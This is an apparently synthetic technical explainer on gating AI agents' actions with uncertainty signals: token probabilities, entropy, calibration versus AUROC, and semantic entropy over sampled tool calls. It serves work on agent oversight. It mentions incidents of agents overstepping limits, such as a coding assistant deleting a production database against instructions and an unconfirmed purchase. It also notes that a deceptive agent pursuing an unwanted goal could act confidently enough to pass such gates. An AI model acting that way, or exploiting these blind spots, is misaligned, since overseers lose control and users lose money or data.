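# Sampling entropy and self-consistency as gates on AI agents' actions

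## What an action gate does and how its signal is judged

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and reading the results. An action is a tool call with its arguments, or a message to a user. An observation is the tool's result or the user's reply. The full sequence of actions and observations on one task is a run, usually called a "trajectory" in research papers. An action gate is a rule applied after the agent proposes an action and before the action is executed. Depending on the action's score, the gate either lets it proceed or stops it for a question, an automatic check or a human decision.

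The score can come from many sources. In October 2026 OpenAI added an option to its Agents API in which a model approves or denies tool requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk. Other gates use the agent's own uncertainty, measured by how widely its probabilities spread over the possible next words or how much its answers differ when it answers the same question several times. These scores are appealing largely because they need no written policy or separate reviewer.

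### A refund, and what can go wrong with it

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents. In one task, a simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and Davis prefers whichever saves more money. The agent has to look up the prices and work out that the return would save 54.04 dollars and the exchange 41.64. The correct action is then a single call to the tool `return_delivered_order_items`, with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card to refund.

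The agent could choose the exchange instead, or return the wrong item. If the payment method is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and no harm is done. Other mistaken calls succeed, and the agent cannot correct them with a second call because the order permits only one return or exchange. Seven of the shop's fifteen tools write to the database, so a designer can gate those seven and leave the look-ups ungated.

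Messages need gating too, because a message can itself be the wrong action. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a customer demands a refund far above the small credit that the policy allows, and the larger sum needs an approval from Finance that does not exist. The agent would be wrong to promise the refund or to claim that Finance already has the request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

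Any measure of how well a gate works depends on which actions are labelled wrong. τ-bench grades the whole run rather than each action, by comparing the final database with the only correct one and checking that the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy, for example by issuing the right return without asking the customer to confirm. Grading each step separately is also difficult because whether a step achieved its local goal may depend on what happens later, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

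### Token probabilities, temperature and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text roughly the length of a short word. At each position it computes a number z, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Suppose there are three candidates for the next token in a tool call, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability to 0.87, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 0.51.

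Shannon entropy condenses that spread into one number:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one token has all the probability and one when two tokens share it equally. For the three tokens above, it is 1.20 bits at T = 1, 0.64 at T = 0.5 and 1.47 at T = 2, so an entropy value means little without the temperature. The formula also works for probabilities over whole answers or actions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists entropy among the most popular measures of uncertainty, together with the negative log probability of what the model wrote. If sampling at T = 1 drew the 0.09 token, the second measure would be about 3.5 bits. A tool call is also text, so the tokens in its item numbers and card numbers have probabilities too.

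Outsiders often cannot obtain these quantities. Oh and colleagues report that most frontier models do not consistently provide output probabilities, and Rabanser and colleagues found no adjustable temperature on the reasoning models they tested. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, runs are not exactly repeatable, because rounding in the arithmetic can vary with server load and one changed token early in a run can lead to a different sequence of actions.

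### One thousand actions

Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. A gate stops the 100 actions with the highest uncertainty, including 30 of the wrong ones. The other 900 proceed, including the remaining 20 wrong ones.

The standard terms for this come from selective prediction, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selection function that acts as a gate: it equals 1 when a confidence score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases that the function accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same two definitions for language models. In the example, coverage is 90%, and selective risk falls from 5% to 20/900, or 2.2%. However, the gate also holds up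 70 correct actions, more than two for every error it stops.

The 2.2% risk falls between the results of a random gate and a perfect one. A gate that stopped 100 actions at random would catch five errors on average and leave the risk at 5%. A gate that ranked the actions perfectly would stop all 50 errors within its first 50 stops, so its risk at 90% coverage would be zero. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from that ideal at a given coverage the selective classification gap. A stricter threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. Under some assumptions, labelled past cases can be used to choose a threshold with a guaranteed level of risk.

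Whether 2.2% makes the agent reliable enough depends on the cost of a wrongly allowed action. Suppose a human check costs $4 and always finds the error, and a wrong refund costs $54. Without the gate, the 50 errors in 1,000 actions cost $2,700. With the gate, the 20 remaining errors cost $1,080 and the 100 checks cost $400, for a total of $1,480. Checking every action would cost $4,000. If an error cost $500 instead, the gate's total would rise to $10,400, and checking everything would be much cheaper. If an error cost $10, the total with the gate would be $600, slightly more than the $500 lost without it. With these catch rates, the gate is the cheapest of the three policies only when an error costs between about 3.3 and 45 times as much as a check.

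Real costs are rarely so simple. Geifman and El-Yaniv worked with a target risk instead, partly because they considered costs hard to state in many applications. But selective risk in its usual form counts every error equally. If one of the 50 errors is a 5,000-dollar payment and the gate misses it, the number of errors that get through it still falls by 60%, but the money lost to errors falls by only about 21%.

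Rabanser and colleagues cite incidents including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. They keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophic failures. They also argue that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it runs unsupervised.

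### Ranking and calibration

People may call an uncertainty signal "good" in either of two senses. One is that it ranks well, scoring failures as more uncertain than successes. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

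The other meaning is calibration, the match between confidence and frequency: of all actions with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

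The result depends somewhat on the number of bins and where their edges lie, and these choices sometimes change which of two methods looks better.

The 1,000 actions show that a signal can have a low calibration error and still rank right actions above wrong ones only moderately well. Suppose the signal is 0.99 for the 900 actions that pass and 0.90 for the 100 that the gate stops. Accuracy is 97.8% in the large group and 70% in the small one, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.031. The AUROC compares each of the 50 wrong actions with each of the 950 right ones, which makes 47,500 pairs. The wrong action has the lower confidence in 30 × 880 = 26,400 pairs, and another 19,700 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (26,400 + 9,850) / 47,500, or about 0.763.

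Now change the numbers on the scale and leave the actions alone:

| Confidence on the 900 and on the 100 | ECE | AUROC | Actions stopped if the gate requires 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.031 | 0.763 | 100 |
| 0.978 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.763 | 100 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.441 | 0.763 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first three rows differ by a strictly increasing rescaling, which preserves the order of every pair. AUROC is a sum over pairs, so the rescaling leaves it unchanged, as Song, Li and Liu (2026) show in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*. A designer who wants to stop the most uncertain tenth of actions can use any of the three scales. If the designer instead reads the score as a probability and requires 0.95, the gate works on two of the scales and blocks every action on the other. The last row is the constant forecast, which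 Lin and colleagues use as a warning. It is perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the actions are right, but a gate can't use it to tell right actions from wrong ones.

For gating, ranking comes first, because a strictly increasing recalibration can correct the confidence values afterwards but can't change their order. Changing the softmax temperature is a partial exception. It can change the order because it acts on the logits before they become a confidence score. Take one token with logit 1 against a single rival at 0, and another with logit 3 against ten rivals at 0. At T = 1 the first has the higher probability, 0.73 against 0.67. At T = 0.5 the second leads, 0.98 against 0.88. In practice the effect seems small. On a standard set of images, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately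 trained networks, which reorders cases, narrowed the gap the most.

In language models, too, better calibration does not always come with better ranking. Song and colleagues tracked the reliability of mathematical reasoning while the model was still writing. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, their tracker, using only a plain numerical score, improved the Brier score (the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome) by 0.182, but its AUROC was 0.107 below that of the best simple baseline. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Ranking had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and file handling, where it was worse in some of the newest models. A vendor's report of better calibration is therefore weak evidence that a gate will catch more errors.

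AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a signal works at a particular one. If a team can review only 100 of every 1,000 actions, it will review the most uncertain tenth, and two signals with equal AUROC can catch quite different numbers of errors there.

### The assumption under test

Gating actions on uncertainty assumes that a model about to make an error will be uncertain. Oh and colleagues state this as a requirement that uncertainty should be lower, on average, in successful runs than in failed ones. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) calls uncertainty a natural signal for deciding when to intervene, since intervening at every step adds computation and may disrupt runs that are going well. *LProp* (2026) adds a reason specific to agents, which is that later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise if an earlier step passes it on without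 its uncertainty.

Entropy measures the spread of the model's own probabilities. Its formula doesn't include whether the answer is correct, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong item number and 0.01 to the right one, the entropy is 0.08 bits, the same as if the two probabilities were swapped. Whether low entropy goes with being right is an empirical question, and there are four known ways this relationship can fail.

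Post-training can make a gate's signal less reliable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human preferences or on rewards for completed tasks, which can concentrate its probabilities on favoured outputs whether or not they are correct. Distribution shift, a change in the tasks, users or tools after the gate has been tested, can also make the signal less reliable. When Rabanser and Papernot increasingly corrupted test images, or used cancer scans from a hospital system absent from the training data, the classifiers moved further from the ideal ordering and made errors with high confidence.

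A model may also hold a false belief firmly and repeat it in every sample, giving low entropy and full agreement despite the error. This is a common concern with agents, whose mistakes Lin and colleagues describe as early, confident and impossible to repair. Deception is a different kind of failure because the harmful action need not be a mistake from the model's perspective. If training has left a model with a goal that its developers did not want, an action that serves that goal can have high probability and appear in every sample. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated and still pursue goals that conflict with what the user intends. An AUROC measured on honest mistakes does not show whether the signal would detect such actions.

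## Token probabilities and token entropy

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any uncertainty signal for a gate. The model already computes them as it writes a tool call, so the gate needs no further samples. But the gate must combine fifty or more probabilities into one score, and the common formulas can rate the same action very differently.

### From fifty probabilities to one score

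Suppose an action has L tokens, and pⱼ is the probability the model gave to the j-th token in light of the prompt and every token before it. Sequence probability multiplies them:

SP = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

This product shrinks with length. Fifty tokens at 0.99 each give 0.605, and 200 such tokens give 0.134, although the model is equally sure of every token. A gate with one threshold for all actions would tend to stop long messages and pass short tool calls. The length-normalised form corrects for this by taking the L-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

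LNSP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

It equals 0.99 for both lengths. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested both formulas on agents, along with an entropy score. At each position the entropy score takes the K most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes

TE@K = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Token entropy can be converted into a confidence score by dividing the entropy at each position by log K, its largest possible value for K candidate tokens, subtracting the result from 1, and averaging over the positions.

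SP and LNSP need only the probability of each token the model wrote. Entropy also needs the probabilities of the alternatives, and exact entropy needs them for the entire vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. Providers that return probabilities usually return only the top few, which is why K appears in the formula. Leaving out the other tokens can make the entropy much too low. For example, if one token has probability 0.5, four have 0.025 each, and forty more share the remaining 0.4 equally, the full entropy is 3.69 bits, but the entropy over the top five is 0.98 bits.

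### One doubtful digit

For example, a model might write a payment call of fifty tokens, giving 49 of them a probability of 0.99 each and splitting its probability evenly between two digits at one position in the account number. The table compares this call with one where all fifty tokens have probability 0.99. It assumes that wherever a token has probability 0.99, the remaining 0.01 goes to a single other token.

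| Score | Probabilities it needs | No doubtful digit | One digit at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | The written token | 0.605 | 0.306 |
| Length-normalised probability | The written token | 0.990 | 0.977 |
| Average entropy-based confidence, K = 5 | The top five tokens | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| Average margin between the top two tokens | The top two tokens | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Minimum token probability | The written token | 0.990 | 0.500 |

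The agent has an even chance of paying the wrong account, but the averages barely change. A harmless call whose fifty tokens all had probability 0.97 would get a lower length-normalised score than this payment. The doubtful digit halves the sequence probability to 0.306, but a 118-token action with no doubtful digit would score about the same. Only the minimum token probability makes the problem obvious, and it also shows which token is in doubt.

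A model's uncertainty about an account number often shows at just one position, because each token's probability depends on the tokens already written. If a customer has accounts ending in 4417 and 4471, the uncertainty appears at the third of these digits. Once the model has written a 1 there, it can copy the final 7 with near certainty, even if the other account was the right one.

### Two words for the same act

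The minimum token probability can be low even when only the wording is uncertain. Suppose an agent writing a message about a file splits its probability evenly between "delete" and "remove". The entropy at that position is one bit and the minimum token probability is at most 0.5, as with the doubtful digit, but the act is the same either way. A split between "delete" and "keep" would also give one bit. A message with ten even splits between synonyms has a sequence probability below 0.001, even if every version makes the customer the same promise.

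*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for factual questions. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them. A gate that ignores this will hold up correct actions, mostly messages, because a message can be worded in many ways. Tool calls can vary less because the developer fixes the names of the tools and their arguments. The problem can still occur in free-text arguments such as search queries, or in shell commands, where `rm` and `unlink` can delete the same file.

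### Which tokens to score

An agent's turn may include written reasoning, a tool name, and arguments wrapped in brackets, quotation marks and field names. The designer has to decide which of these tokens to score. Much of the wrapping follows from the tool's specification, so the model gives it probabilities near 1, and including it pulls any average towards 1. If the account number in the example takes up eight of the fifty tokens, scoring those eight alone lowers the length-normalised probability from 0.977 to 0.909.

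The tool name is worth scoring separately. In the refund task from τ-bench, the first token or so of the name already shows whether the agent has chosen a return or an exchange, and the later tokens only complete the name. Among the arguments, the most useful positions to score are the values that determine who gets the money, how much, and for which item. Taking the minimum over those values avoids dilution by punctuation and most synonyms. But this requires a separate rule for each tool, which removes some of the appeal of a gate that needs no written policies.

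Reasoning creates a more serious difficulty. The model writes its action after its reasoning, and the action's probabilities depend on it. If r stands for the reasoning and a for the action, the overall probability of the action is

p(a) = Σᵣ p(r) × p(a | r)

A gate that scores the action's tokens measures only p(a | r), the probability of the action a given the one piece of reasoning r that the model sampled. Suppose an agent must refund either a credit card or a gift card. Its reasoning settles on the credit card in 60% of samples and the gift card in 40%, and it then names the chosen card with probability 0.99. Over all samples, the credit card has a probability of 0.598, and the entropy of the choice is 0.97 bits. Once the reasoning is written, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, whichever card it settled on. If the gift card is the wrong choice, about 40% of refunds go to the wrong card,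 and in nearly all of those the agent named the card with probability 0.99.

Kadavath and colleagues write that their models had no way to distinguish tokens they had generated from tokens supplied by someone else. So if a model writes the wrong order number in its reasoning, that number can influence later tokens much as a number from the customer would.

Scoring the reasoning too might capture some of the uncertainty that the action's tokens miss, at the point where the text turns towards one card or the other. But that point would be hard to find, because reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens and the same idea can be worded in many ways. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the action's tokens and left the reasoning to future work.

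*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda et al., 2025) found that models that reason step by step tended to be better calibrated on open-ended questions. But a well-calibrated score may still fail to separate right actions from wrong ones.

### Calibration of base models

Much of the interest in token probabilities as a measure of knowledge comes from 2022 experiments by Kadavath and colleagues. They tested base models (models trained only to predict text) with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from several collections, including BIG Bench, a large and varied set of tasks. Each prompt labeled the possible answers with letters, and the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to each letter with how often that letter was correct. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA,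 a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

The results depended heavily on the question format. The model saw all the options before it chose, and each option was a single token, so an answer's probability could not be split among paraphrases. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. Models also looked miscalibrated after RLHF, but adjusting the temperature largely fixed this.

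Some agent decisions resemble these questions, such as choosing among the tools listed in the prompt or between two cards on a customer's record. Writing a free-text message resembles them much less. The "none of the above" result is also a reason for caution, because the right decision for an agent is sometimes to call none of its tools. The results come from exam questions given to base models, so they are weak evidence about a current agent in the middle of a task.

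### Comparisons with other signals

Abbasli and colleagues tested recent models on open-ended question answering and found them overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. They also concluded that existing metrics do not capture the range of meanings and wordings in longer answers.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared token scores with other signals of whether an agent had succeeded at a task. They ran five models, including gpt-4o-mini and the open-weight MiniMax-M3, on 478 tasks. Of these, 200 came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool calls, and 278 came from the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. For each task they recorded one run at temperature zero, with the five most likely tokens at every position, and three more runs at temperature 0.7. They measured how well each score predicted whether the first run had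 succeeded.

On BFCL, where token scores did best, the entropy score reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the five models, while P(True) reached 0.75 to 0.85 for all five. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when asked, after the last action, whether the run succeeded. The probability of an action's tokens reflects how predictable the wording was. P(True) is also a token probability, but it reflects the model's answer to a question about success, and each possible answer is a single token, much as in the lettered questions of 2022.

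The best token score for each model and dataset averaged 0.628, compared with 0.691 for the better of two self-assessments (P(True) and a confidence stated in words) and 0.705 for the best comparison of the actions taken in repeated runs. These averages favour the token scores, because the researchers could pick the best of at least twelve variants for each model and dataset but only the better of two self-assessments. Of 240 results for token scores, 91 were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, although only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. The results depended heavily on how the scores from separate turns were combined. The choice of formula often mattered less, because entropy broadly tracked the length-normalised probability and including alternative tokens therefore added little.

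These results are an imperfect guide for designing gates because both benchmarks, like τ-bench, grade whole runs. They don't directly credit a score for flagging a wrong account number in one call. Many of the intervals are also wide, typically about 0.10 on either side in the comparisons with more data. Still, the results are evidence against using an off-the-shelf token score without testing it on the model and tasks in question.

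### Access to probabilities and sampling settings

Outside developers cannot run that test on many of the leading models. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lists no change to this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons, so developers cannot run the test on it either. The instruction does not apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when their reasoning is switched off. A designer who wants token probabilities from these three models must therefore give up their reasoning, which probably makes the agent weaker.

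Token probabilities may also be unavailable for tool calls. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, documents log probabilities for the tokens in a message's content, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. Tool calls are in a separate field, and the page documents no probabilities for them. Bouchard and Chauhan got around this by having the agent write each action as ordinary text. Using gpt-4o-mini on the retail tasks, they found no statistically significant difference in success rates between this method and tool calls.

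Anthropic's models are similarly restricted. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the two settings that limit sampling to the most likely tokens, and reasoning is always on. The guide's list of baseline settings has none for log probabilities. For the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1.0 as the only temperature a request may specify. Anthropic's own interface returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.8 sets a non-default temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) imply that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts one.

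Token probabilities are available mainly for open-weight models. Anyone running one can read its logits directly, and some hosting companies also return probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan obtained the top five at each position from Together AI for four models, including MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5-9B. Developers who use closed models can still send the same request several times and compare the results, at the sampling settings the provider has chosen.

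## Semantic entropy: uncertainty over meanings

A model may have no doubt about what to promise a customer and still spread its probability over ten ways of wording the promise. Semantic entropy is a score designed to ignore the wording. A program samples several answers to the same prompt, puts answers with the same meaning into one group, and computes the entropy over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method for question answering in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). In their illustration, a model gives three answers to "What is the capital of France?": "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Once the two versions of Paris share a group, it is 0.33. (Nats are the units of entropy with natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits.)

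### Sampling, grouping and summing

The program first draws several answers, usually ten. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled them at a temperature of 1 and drew one more at 0.1 as the model's actual answer. For an agent, each sample is a proposed action, and the program must collect these actions without executing them.

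Each sample should include fresh reasoning. For the agent whose reasoning settles on the credit card in 60% of samples and the gift card in the rest, ten calls sampled after the same reasoning would nearly all agree, while ten calls with fresh reasoning would split about six to four, an entropy of 0.67 nats. Sampling with fresh reasoning can therefore detect uncertainty that doesn't show up in the probabilities of the action's own tokens.

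The program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. Both directions matter, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse. The program puts the question before each answer, since "Paris" alone does not state anything. Kuhn and colleagues judged entailment with DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They checked it against 300 answers that they had labelled by hand, and it was right for 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on another. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches, so ten answers need at most 45 comparisons.

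The last step turns the groups into a number. If c is a group and s a sampled string in it, the likelihood-weighted version is

p(c) = Σ p(s) over the distinct strings s in c, divided by the total for all groups

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The division is needed because the samples cover only some of the strings the model could write. Farquhar and colleagues also replaced p(s) with its length-normalised form, which they admit has little theoretical justification. The count-based version sets p(c) to the share of samples in the group and applies the same entropy formula. It needs no token probabilities, so it also works with closed models. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

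### Ten proposed refunds

Suppose an agent handles a complaint, and ten samples of its next action come out as follows:

| Proposed action | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Escalate to a person | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Refund $400 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The count-based semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.80 nats. It would be zero if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

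For the likelihood-weighted version, suppose the three calls have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the entropy is 0.70. The string for the $40 refund came up seven times, but its probability is counted only once. Adding it seven times would count likelihood twice, because sampling already favours likely strings, and the entropy would drop to 0.30. This mistake matters more for tool calls than for prose, where two samples rarely match word for word.

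If the grouping step wrongly merges the two refunds, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50. A gate that stops anything above 0.6 would have stopped this case without the merge, but now lets it through. The grouping step can also wrongly separate calls that mean the same thing. If every call includes a free-text reason and the program groups only identical strings, the seven $40 refunds may become seven groups, and the entropy rises to 2.16.

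Even with perfect grouping, the score describes the situation, not the action the agent is about to take. The entropy is 0.80 whether the agent proposes a $40 refund or a $400 one. The designer has to compare the $400 proposal with the samples to notice that nine of the ten differ from it. Ten samples can also miss a rare action. If the model would refund $400 in 5% of samples, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten contains that refund.

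### When two actions are the same

Entailment models are trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, so they may not treat one extra zero in a function call's argument as a change in meaning. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, got bad results when they used entailment to group function calls. They then grouped calls with identical text, which separates $40 from $400 but also separates calls that differ only in spacing or argument order. Parsing each call into its syntax tree and grouping calls with the same function and inputs worked better, and consistently improved the uncertainty scores based on several samples.

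Parsing still fails to group some equivalent actions, such as `rm` and `unlink` on the same file, or refunds to "the original payment method" and to the card ending in 4417 when that card is the original payment method. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) recommends computing entropy over classes of equivalent calls when one call can take many forms, for example when the tool is a language model that accepts questions in plain English. For generated code, *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups sampled programs by what they do, using symbolic execution, which traces a program with symbols in place of particular inputs.

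The natural rule for a gate is to treat two actions as the same if executing either one now would have the same effect. This means that the same money goes to the same account, the same records change, and the customer receives the same promises. A program comparing actions can ignore argument order and, in most shops, the free-text reason for a refund, but it must compare amounts, account numbers and dates exactly. For messages, entailment remains a sensible test, preferably with a separate check on the numbers.

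Whether two answers should count as the same can depend on context. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the program put them in separate groups and the entropy was high, although the difference probably didn't matter. If an agent were booking a delivery, a missing day would matter a great deal.

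Long messages cause another difficulty, because two messages may agree on the refund but disagree on the delivery date. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into single claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true, but a customer message with four claims would need 72 extra answers.

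### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT base models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about as many reading-comprehension questions from CoQA. With the largest model, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Simply counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into an average of 3.9 groups when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. A temperature of 0.5 worked best, since lower values gave too little variety and higher ones gave too many bad answers.

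The 2024 study tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and simple arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). Another method, which unlike semantic entropy requires training, used a classifier to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal states. It had an AUROC of 0.687 and did worse on kinds of questions absent from its training data.

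Farquhar and colleagues targeted one type of error, which they call confabulation, where an answer is both wrong and arbitrary, so another random draw could change it. They say the method does not address errors that a model makes consistently. They also withheld the reference passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. Agents, however, usually have relevant information, such as the customer's record and the shop's policy.

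### Rankings in later benchmarks

The method has continued to work well on short answers to factual questions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) tested it on Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral models with four of the same question sets. With five samples per question, count-based semantic entropy had a higher average AUROC than both P(True) and the likelihood of a single answer in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

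Semantic entropy ranked far lower in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues that covers 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, code and tool calls. It came between 13th and 16th among the 17 scores compared on each of four Llama and Qwen models, with an average AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62. On tool calls it reached 0.58 to 0.63, while perplexity, which is the inverse of the length-normalised probability and needs only one generation, reached 0.66 to 0.83.

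Part of this gap probably comes from how the benchmark computed semantic entropy. OpenHalDet and the 2025 study by Ciosek and colleagues both tested Llama-3.2-3B with five samples at a temperature of 1. Their results nearly agree on TriviaQA, at 0.79 and 0.78 respectively, but differ on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, at 0.53 and 0.86. OpenHalDet's prompts asked for step-by-step solutions, and an entailment model may well fail to match two long solutions that reach the same answer. The benchmark used the same entailment model on JSON-formatted tool calls. It also weighted each sample by its likelihood and summed the weights in each group, apparently without removing duplicates, which is the double counting in the refund example. Semantic entropy's low ranking in the benchmark is therefore good evidence against applying the prose method unchanged, but weaker evidence against semantic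 entropy with a suitable grouping rule.

Ye and colleagues give the fairer test for actions, since they adapted the grouping. They ran eight open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters on single-turn tasks from BFCL and drew ten samples per task. On the four kinds of answerable task combined, the average AUROCs with exact-text grouping were:

| Score | Generations used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
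| Sequence probability | 1 | 0.76 |
| Minimum token probability | 1 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, likelihood-weighted | 10 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, count-based | 10 | 0.72 |
| Entropy without grouping | 10 | 0.68 |

The standard error for a single model is almost 0.03, so the differences are modest. Even with the syntax-tree grouping, Ye and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy has no clear advantage over the sequence probability of one call. This is plausible because semantic entropy helped with prose mainly by removing differences in wording, and a tool call leaves little room for them. A designer with access to token probabilities should therefore try sequence probability, which needs only one call, before drawing ten samples. For a closed model that doesn't return token probabilities, count-based semantic entropy ranks errors almost as well. The experiment tested only single requests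 to small models. An agent that reasons at length before acting may gain more from sampling, for the reason given in the credit-card example.

### Cutting the cost of sampling

Generating the samples takes nearly all the time needed to compute semantic entropy. Timings in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) imply that it took 92 to 97% of the time on one set of questions, depending on the model. If an agent takes twenty actions in a run, ten samples for each means 200 extra generations, each with its own reasoning. Gating only the tools that write to a database reduces the number of actions that need sampling, perhaps to two or three per run.

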